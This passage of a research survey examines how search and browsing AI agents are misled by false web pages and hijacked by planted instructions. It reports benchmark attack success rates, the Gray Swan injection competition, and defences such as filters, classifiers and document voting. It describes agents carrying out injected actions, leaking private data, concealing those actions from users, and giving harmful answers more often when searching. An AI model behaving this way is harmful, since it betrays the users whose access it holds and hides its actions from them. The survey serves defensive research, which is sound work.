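| Model | Always searches once | Model decides | Deep research |
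|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

The safest combination in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the design where the model decides, with an ASR of 4.6%. The choice of model thus mattered at least as much as the design. Deep research was the safest design for four of the five models in the table, and Dong and colleagues' experiments with search budgets suggest that this is largely because it searches more. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which failed over three times as often in deep research as in the design where the model decides.

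GPT-5-mini's resistance may be related to how it weighs sources. Dong and colleagues collected 842 summaries of its reasoning from the always-search design. The model failed in 15% of cases where the summary discussed the credibility of the sources and 35% where it did not, though this is only a correlation. The model did not fail less often when the summary warned against the unreliable page in particular (19% with such a warning, 14% without).

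Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist. In the always-search design, the average attack success rate across all models was 72.9% for misinformation and 55.3% for prompt injection. The gap widens when the agent does more research. For GPT-4.1-mini, moving from a single search to deep research cut the success rate of prompt injection from 88.9% to 9.4%, but that of misinformation only from 96.7% to 77.2%. One reason may be that the false claims concern supposed events after the model's training, such as newly discovered side effects of a drug. The training data then contains nothing to check them against, and the real web may not address them either.

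Users would often have no reason to suspect these answers. A judge model scored how helpful each answer would seem to a user, from 0 to 100, so a false answer could still score well. In the design where the model decides whether to search, the average was 92.2 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it. In the always-search design, however, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 95.7 to 79.3 when the page was present.

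All 17 models came out in 2025, and Dong and colleagues ran the main tests between September and November of that year. The rates measure susceptibility in a simulation, and some choices made the tests milder. For example, the researchers did not ask for persuasive pages, and they put the page last in the list. When the page came first, GPT-4.1-mini's ASR rose to 94.6%. Newer models may well do better on these 300 cases, but the results from *DRNOISE* and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the underlying weakness remained in mid-2026.

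### Harmful requests and ordinary pages

In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the user asks an innocent question and one page is bad. Zhan and colleagues instead gave agents harmful requests, such as how to track someone's location without consent, and let them search the same copy of Wikipedia as in the accuracy tests. They tested whether a model that refuses such requests without search still refuses them when it can search.

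Language models often answer harmful requests at a higher rate when they work as search agents. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave a harmful answer 14.3% of the time on its own and 27.3% of the time as a search agent. Training it to answer factual questions better through search raised the rate further, to 36.3%. The safest of the four models, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, went from 1.9% on its own to 11.2% as a search agent, while the largest, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed almost no change. On a set of requests written to get around a model's safety training, the rates were already above 50% without search and mostly changed little with it.

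Zhan and colleagues propose that an agent may treat a harmful request as a research topic. It looks up court cases, perhaps to describe the legal consequences, and then summarises the operational details in them. In this account, the agent gives a harmful answer instead of a refusal because of the retrieved text, much as it can give a wrong answer instead of a correct one.

The agents gave harmful answers most often when their own search queries were harmful, but this alone does not show that searching was the cause, because an agent already inclined to comply may also be more likely to search. The version that always retrieves passages provides better evidence because the model cannot choose whether to search. In that version, Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose to 51.0%, nearly twice that of the agent that could decline to search. The model's instructions also differed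 between the versions, so the passages may not account for the whole increase.

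## How do instructions planted in a web page take control of an agent?

Unlike a false page, which misinforms an agent, a planted instruction changes what the agent tries to do. The agent reads the instruction during an ordinary task, treats it as part of that task, and carries it out with whatever access the user has granted. In tests that developers published in 2026, single attempts succeeded against the most resistant models well under 1% of the time, but attackers who could keep trying succeeded considerably more often.

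### From a published page to an action

Prompt injection can also be direct, when the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model, and the victim is the user, who may never find out. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. Greshake and colleagues were the first to describe the indirect form in full.

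Suppose a user gives an agent access to their email and calendar and asks it to find a restaurant for a work dinner. Weeks earlier, an outsider published a page about restaurants that also contains text addressed to AI agents. The outsider does not need to know who the user is. The agent's search returns the page, and software adds the page's text to the agent's context. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since the page is on topic and the agent had a good reason to open it.

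The model has to work out what to do from a single sequence of tokens, some from the user and some from strangers. It usually treats a web page as material to summarise, but if an attack succeeds, it treats the stranger's text as a request to carry out. It might forward a private message, using the same tools and permissions as in any other task. The email server receives a valid request from a program the user has authorised, and nothing in the request shows that a web page prompted it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

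An attacker can exploit the model's judgement about whose instructions to follow, without a password or a flaw in the browser. This judgement is difficult because the agent can't ignore every instruction it finds on a page. A user who asks it to install a program, for example, wants it to follow the steps in the program's documentation. The agent therefore has to decide whether each instruction serves the user's purpose. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found was hard to judge because it presented a payment as one more step of the installation.

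According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, an attacker also doesn't need to choose particular users or systems, because a single hostile passage on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

### Slanted answers, leaked data and unwanted actions

If an agent can only write text, the worst a planted instruction can cause is a bad answer. The imitation DeBank site that Zscaler found was meant to produce one. The effect on the user is similar to that of a poisoned document, but a poisoned document has to supply some evidence for its false claim, while an instruction can specify the conclusion without any. An instruction is also easier for a model to reject on principle, because web pages are supposed to provide information, not direct the agent. This may partly explain why misinformation was harder to resist than prompt injection in Dong and colleagues'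 tests.

An agent can leak data only if it can see something private and has a way to send it out. In an example from Anthropic, an email contains hidden instructions for the agent summarising it to send recent internal messages to an outsider. A real flaw of this type, called EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and mail. It let an attacker extract data without any action by the user, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Taking away an agent's ability to send email reduces this risk but may not remove it, because any request to an outside server can carry information.

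Unwanted actions include deletions, changes to settings and payments, like those for the worthless licence in Zscaler's sandbox. Dziemian and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which an agent that sorts email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. Marking email as read is normal for such an agent, so a filter that looks for unusual behaviour might well let it pass. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when an agent has private data and can also act for the user, which is true of most useful office assistants.

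Users often have little chance to notice that an agent has been hijacked. Most read only its final response, and the agent may leave the harmful action out or invent an innocent explanation for it. Many products show a record of every tool the agent used, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to check in practice. Users at least see a slanted answer, but they may discover a leak or a quiet change to a mailbox only through its consequences.

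### A public competition with 464 attackers

In March 2026 Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a three-week competition to hijack agents, run by the security company Gray Swan with a $40,000 prize pool. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

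The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18, wrote or reviewed code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in 8. Each scenario began partway through an innocent task. The participant wrote one piece of outside content, such as a product review, a code comment or part of a web page, and the agent then took its next turn, which could include several tool calls. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take.

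In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. One criterion was always concealment, meaning that the response must not reveal the injection or the harmful action. Of the other nine scenarios, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

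This definition makes the headline rates lower than the rate at which agents did something harmful. Roughly,

$$\text{ASR} \approx P(\text{harmful action}) \times P(\text{response passes} \mid \text{harmful action}).$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its responses then passed the second check about 53% of the time, which multiplies to the published ASR of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in only 1–3% of attempts, and Opus 4.5's responses then passed the second check about 24% of the time. For someone more worried about stolen money than about secrecy, the first rate is more relevant, and it is about twice the ASR for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times the ASR for Opus 4.5.

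Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. Participants had this information, and it surely helped them. But the concealment rule lowered the rates, as did counting every novice's failed early drafts. An expert's finished attack would do better than the average attempt. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than as an upper bound on vulnerability.

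Attacks also succeeded at different rates across settings: in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used tools, 3.13% on those that operated a computer and 2.51% on those that worked on code. A search agent most resembles the first group because it also receives text from a tool, although few of the scenarios involved web search. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks in the coding scenarios may have been easier to resist because the scenarios came from real coding sessions and so looked more like the models' safety training.

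### Why capable models are not always resistant

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, to see whether more capable models resist attacks better. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance ($p = 0.3$). With only 13 models, it would have to reach about −0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

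A model's capability is only loosely linked to its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The Claude and GPT-5 models had low attack success rates as a group. Within the Claude family, resistance rose with capability, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also both more capable and more resistant than the older Nova 1 Premier.

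Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and its training matter more than its general ability. This is plausible, because answering science questions and refusing injected instructions are different skills. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a request doesn't fit the task, but it is also better at understanding the request and carrying it out. Models from one developer also share much of their training, including any training against injection. The evidence that family matters is thin, however, because six of the nine developers entered only one model each.

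A second experiment suggests that training can quickly change how well a model family resists attacks. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. These attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL was the least, with 53%.

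In the same experiment, attacks carried over between models mainly in one direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had beaten, so any single result depends partly on chance.

This one-way pattern matters for web pages because someone who publishes a page cannot choose which agent will read it, and an attack that works on the most resistant model will probably work on most of the others. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so attackers don't always need to tailor the text to the agent or the task. This fits with the heavy copying that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, though most of the copied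 text was far cruder than a winning entry.

All the models in the competition date from 2025. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of them to be fair to models without it. Turning it off may have made some models easier to hijack. The repeated attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

### What the developers report

Gray Swan has turned later rounds of the competition into a benchmark, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from it. Anthropic used a version with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the chance was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, it was 0.5% and 5.5%.

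OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a larger version with 1,810 attacks from the first half of the year. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs its own test, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the injections. Those attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

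| Test | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attack | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
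| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder, a technology news site. Smaller models often do worse. Anthropic measured 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two members of the GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna. Cross reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Sol 97.13% resistant to indirect injection, a failure rate of 2.87%. These models are no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both appeared in November.

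Direct injection is now a much smaller problem than indirect injection for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and its failure rate in the indirect test was about 75 times as high. One likely reason is that a chatbot can refuse a suspicious user, whereas an agent must keep using a page's contents while ignoring any instructions in them.

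### Why the tests give different rankings

GPT-5.6 Sol appears three times in the table, with rates of 3.77%, 20.0% and 27.0%. A fourth figure, 3.1%, is its rate for a single attempt in the smaller Gray Swan test. The set of attacks, the number of attempts and the protection around the model vary across these figures, and the version behind the model's name may vary too.

Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, which allows a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant, and only if the ratios would hold for a different set of attacks. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through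 their public services, which may have had some. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on.

Participants in the competition developed some of the attacks against particular models, so those models face attacks tailored to their weaknesses. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison for this reason.

Two models can rank in opposite order on different tests, which a single score for resistance to injection would hide. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 less than half as often as against Sonnet 5. But when Anthropic tested both models in a web browser without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

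The browser test is the closest of these to what a search agent does, and it produced the best-known result for Opus 5. Anthropic built 129 environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, and allowed ten attempts in each. No attempt succeeded when the model ran in auto mode, which adds software that inspects incoming content and blocks risky actions. Without these safeguards, and with extended reasoning on, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 of the 129 environments had at least one successful attack. Under the same conditions, Opus 4.8 had at least one successful attack in 81 environments.

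Zero successes is an excellent result, but the true rate may be higher. If something never happens in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Ten attempts in one environment are too similar to count as independent, so it is safer to take $n = 129$. The result is then compatible with attackers breaking up to 2.3% of such scenarios. It also covers only the attacks that Anthropic's testers thought of. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

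Attacks become less useful as tests once developers know them. OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier evaluations, including one for injection through search and function calls, because recent models pass nearly all of the tests. Anthropic has retired an external benchmark for the same reason and warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A model that scores well on such a set may still fail against a new attack. Both companies now give more weight to tests in which people or programs adapt their attacks.

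### What happens when an attacker can try again

An attacker who fails once can change the text and try again. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, repeated attempts made attacks much more likely to succeed, but less so than this formula predicts. Without safeguards, attacks on an agent that operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, would give 86% after only ten and practically 100% after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker could still succeed in most of the scenarios.

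The formula overestimates success because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt in scenario $i$, and let there be $n$ scenarios. The average success rate after $k$ attempts is then

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose that half of the scenarios have $p_i = 0.4$ and the other half cannot be broken. The first attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average, but no number of attempts will take the rate above 50%. The attempts are correlated because a failure makes it more likely that the scenario is one that cannot be broken, and so more likely that the next attempt will fail too.

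Opus 5's results on computer use are an extreme case. Anthropic allowed the attacker 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, about 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where about one in 13 attempts worked.

| Model and test, without added safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success within all attempts | If attempts were independent |
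|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The second and third rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke 1 of 14 scenarios in the second row and 13 of 40 in the third. For a user whose agent does one job, the share of scenarios an attacker can break may be more informative than the average over all attempts. If all the successful attacks come from one scenario, a developer can also try to repair that scenario.

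These tests assume that the attacker can see what the agent did and refine the text. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An attacker who publishes a web page typically gets no feedback from the agents that read it, unless one of them does something the attacker can observe, such as making a payment.

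A web page does have another way to accumulate attempts, because many agents can read it. If $N$ agents read a hostile page and each has an average chance $p$ of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents is

$$N\,p,$$

and correlation does not change this. With $p = 0.2\%$, Opus 5's single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan test, 10,000 readings would produce about 20 hijacked agents. Correlation affects how these cases are spread. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model and perform the same task, the attack may fail on nearly all of them or work on a large share.

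The example assumes a page as persuasive as the attacks in the benchmark, which skilled people wrote while competing for money. Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and few are that persuasive. The danger is greater where an attacker can both write a persuasive injection and bring agents to the page.

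## Which defences keep bad content from swaying the model?

Some published defences remove bad pages before the model reads them, and others try to change how the model reads them. Several do well in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on one browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4%, and a method that compares documents with each other reduced the accuracy lost to one planted page from 28 points to six. All have known weaknesses. Defences against planted instructions do little about false claims, and comparing documents works only when good documents outnumber bad ones.

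### A warning, a filter and the gap between them

The simplest defence is a sentence in the model's instructions warning it about unreliable websites. Dong and colleagues tried this on two agents that search before every answer, using the SafeSearch cases, which place one unreliable page among real results. The warning barely helped, but a filter cut the attack success rate by about half. For the filter, they used GPT-4.1-mini to remove search results it judged unreliable before the agent saw them.

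The filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, a share known as its recall. If the pages it caught were as persuasive as those it missed, a filter with recall $R$ should leave

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{filtered}} = (1-R)\,\text{ASR} \approx 0.56\,\text{ASR},$$

which is close to the measured result. To do better, the filter would have to catch more pages, and this may be difficult. When Dong and colleagues read the filter's reasoning, they found that it had mostly caught pages that were poorly disguised. A careful forger's pages would presumably get through more often. Recall also leaves out the good pages that a filter throws away, any of which might have contradicted a false one.

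In the main SafeSearch tests, GPT-4.1-mini resisted fewer than one bad page in ten when it worked as an agent with a fixed search before each answer. When used as a filter, the same model recognised more than four in ten. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap, because the model can often identify a bad source when asked but still relies on such sources during a task, even after a warning. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap in the research agents they tested.

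One plausible explanation is that the filter only has to judge whether a page is reliable, while the agent has to recommend an antivirus program, so a page that confidently recommends one looks helpful. A warning leaves the agent to judge when to distrust a page, whereas a separate filter does this before the agent starts writing.

More elaborate instructions do not reliably keep bad content from swaying the model. InstructRAG, a method for coping with noisy documents, has the model analyse each document in writing and explain how it reaches its answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by planting an instruction in one of ten documents. When the planted document ranked first, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on a set of news questions fell from 66% to 7% with InstructRAG, but only from 64% to 48% with no defence. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% with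 InstructRAG and 49% without it when the planted document ranked first, but did worse with InstructRAG than without it when that document ranked last.

### Statistical filters

A filter can also look for measurable traces of an attack. Because a poisoned document has to match the target question and support the false answer, it tends to be crowded with words from both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a method called FilterRAG. A small language model reads the question and one document and writes a provisional answer. The software then finds the words in the document that resemble words in the question or the provisional answer, and computes

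$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{total occurrences of those words in the document}}{\text{number of different words in the document}}.$$

The defence discards any document whose density reaches a chosen threshold. In one example, the question is which disease HIV causes, and the attacker wants the model to answer "syphilis". A text that keeps repeating "syphilis" and the question's words would have a high density, while an encyclopedia article on HIV would have a lower one because it covers a much wider range of material.

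Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of the unpoisoned system. They acknowledge that the threshold is hard to set, since a high one lets poisoned documents through and a low one removes clean ones. A short, honest entry on a hospital's question-and-answer page could easily look suspicious by this measure. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, avoids a single threshold by training a small classifier on several measurements.

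Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a defence called RAGuard in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. RAGuard first retrieves more documents than it needs, to dilute the poisoned ones. It then splits each document in two and measures each half's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its words. It removes a document if the two perplexities differ by an unusual amount, if either is unusually high, or if the document resembles the question too closely. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard remained effective against two attacks tailored to evade it.

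The cutoffs for these tests come from a random sample of the collection. At the 2.5% setting Cheng and colleagues give as an example, the comparison of halves flags about 5% of ordinary texts, because it rejects both extremes, and each of the other tests flags at most another 2.5%. The similarity test probably flags more good documents than that in practice. Retrieved documents resemble the question by design, so good ones may well exceed a cutoff based on random texts.

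Bin Munir and colleagues doubt that perplexity can identify poisoned text, because false passages written by language models are often more fluent than genuine web pages. Comparing the halves of a text helps when an attacker has attached an awkward passage to a smooth one, but not when a false article reads well throughout. On the open web, a density filter could also mistake honest sites for attacks, because many of them repeat likely search terms to rank higher.

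### Marking page text and ranking instructions

For planted instructions, a different approach is to make the model treat page text as material to read, never as instructions to follow. Software can wrap each page in delimiters or alter the text in a regular way, such as by putting an unusual character between words. The developer then instructs the model to treat anything marked this way as data. If the delimiters are random and change with every request, a page's author cannot fake the closing one.

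Marking is easy to add and needs no new training, but the model can ignore the markers. Marking also doesn't show whether content is true, since a correctly marked page can still give the wrong dose of a medicine.

Training can strengthen the distinction. The developer ranks the possible sources of instructions, typically putting its own rules first, the user second, and web pages and other tool results last, which should have no authority of their own. It then trains the model on examples where these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. Anthropic uses a version of this for browsing. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), it shows Claude simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, including when they sound official or urgent.

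The effect of this training is hard to measure because successive models differ in many other ways. Anthropic tested browser agents without added safeguards and published the results in its July 2026 system card. With extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With reasoning turned off, the rates were 17.8% and 4.30%. Reasoning made the older model much easier to hijack and the newer one slightly harder, so it is not a dependable defence by itself.

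### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a separate model that scans incoming content for attempts to give the agent orders. When it flags something, the software can block the page, stop the task or change what the agent does next. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context and look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

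On 24 November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of its browser extension without safeguards, with its original launch safeguards, and with improved safeguards. An automated attacker combined injection techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are shares of all attacks each model encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
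|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped 5% to 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the improved ones stopped 80% to 86%. The improvement came from better classifiers and from changes to what happens after they flag an attack, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. It also notes that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems, so skilled people might have done better than the attacker in this test.

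By July 2026, no attack in the browser tests succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards on. Safeguards have made less difference in other settings. When Opus 4.6 operated a desktop computer with safeguards on, a persistent attacker could still succeed in most scenarios. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about 8 pages in a million, so in a million random pages the classifier would flag about 8 real cases and 10,000 clean pages. Attacks may be more common on the pages agents read, but if the software discarded every flagged page, most of the discarded pages would probably still be harmless. This is a reason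 to respond to a flag more mildly, such as by making the agent more cautious.

Defences tested only on fixed attacks tend to do worse against attackers who adapt. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a classifier that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade.

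### Isolate, then aggregate

A classifier that looks for commands will miss a page that gives the wrong date. Comparing documents with each other before answering is one way to catch such errors. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known method, RobustRAG, which is designed so that no page can influence how the model reads the others.

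Suppose a user asks when the town museum opened, and the search returns five pages. Four give 1931, and the fifth, a poisoned document, gives 1913. An ordinary system puts all five into one context, where the poisoned page might also contain a statement that the other four are out of date. RobustRAG instead runs the model once per page, so the poisoned page can affect only one of the five answers, whatever it contains. The model answers 1931 four times and 1913 once, and RobustRAG returns the majority answer, 1931.

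This gives a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. Among the answers from good pages, let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who controls $k'$ pages can add at most $k'$ votes to a rival, so the leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

In the museum example, $4 - 0 > 1$.

Real answers are harder to count, because "1931" and "the museum opened in 1931" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords alone. A second version combines the model's predictions for each page one token at a time. Each page contributes probabilities between 0 and 1, which again limits its influence. If the top two tokens score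 too closely, the system uses the token the model would choose without any pages.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method mainly with one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, the set of news questions that Shen and colleagues also used, it answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. In tests with actual attacks, the method cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The three models tested, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are now old, but the voting guarantee does not depend on the model's age.

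### When the majority is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the good pages that contain the answer outnumber the malicious ones. With three poisoned pages out of five, the false date, 1913, wins the vote by three to two. Irrelevant pages do not count, because RobustRAG leaves out pages that lead the model to reply "I don't know". If only one of the five pages gives the museum's true opening date and the other honest pages don't mention it, one poisoned page is enough for a tie and two are enough to win. On obscure subjects, where few honest pages exist, an attacker might need only a couple of copies of a false page on different sites.

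Isolation also fails when answering requires combining several pages. If one page lists the suppliers with a valid certificate and another lists the suppliers that delivered on time, neither page alone shows which suppliers did both. Xiang and colleagues allow several pages in each group, which helps with such questions but makes each vote easier to corrupt. With every page in one group, the method becomes an ordinary RAG system.

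Bin Munir and colleagues found that RobustRAG lost much of its accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from more than one article. Under attack, it gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time but the correct answer only 5% of the time. The 5% figure is weak evidence, because a rerun with the same setting on 30 questions gave 53.3%, a better setting gave 66.7%, and they could not explain the difference. They had also used a simplified way of extracting keywords. The number of model calls is clearer, at 31 to 36 per question.

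Shen and colleagues' method, ReliabilityRAG, keeps the isolated answers but uses them only to choose which documents to trust. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads those documents in full. If sets tie for largest, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. In an example with two corrupted documents out of five, documents 1, 2 and 3 tie with documents 1, 2 and 5, so the software chooses 1, 2 and 3.

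Reading whole documents preserves detail that keywords lose. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attacks, one of the ten contained a planted instruction. A judge model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | News questions, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 | Biographies, no attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
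| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 56% | 52% | 61.9 | 37.9 | 63.1 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG's performance stayed steady under attack, but it lost about 20 points on biographies even without one. ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing when there was no attack. It also has a mathematical guarantee, but with stricter conditions. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the documents, and the contradiction checker must rarely err. With eight honest documents, for example, the checker must report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. Its overall accuracy was about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet this condition in practice.

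The two teams also disagree about whether a page's search rank is evidence of its reliability, even though Xiang belongs to both. In 2024 Xiang and colleagues declined to use rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent over two decades working to resist such manipulation, so using rank puts a useful extra obstacle in an attacker's way. Their argument is reasonable for popular queries with many established sources. But for an invented software library like the one in Zscaler's report, the attacker's page may well rank first, and preferring higher-ranked pages then helps the attacker.

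### Checking documents against the model's memory

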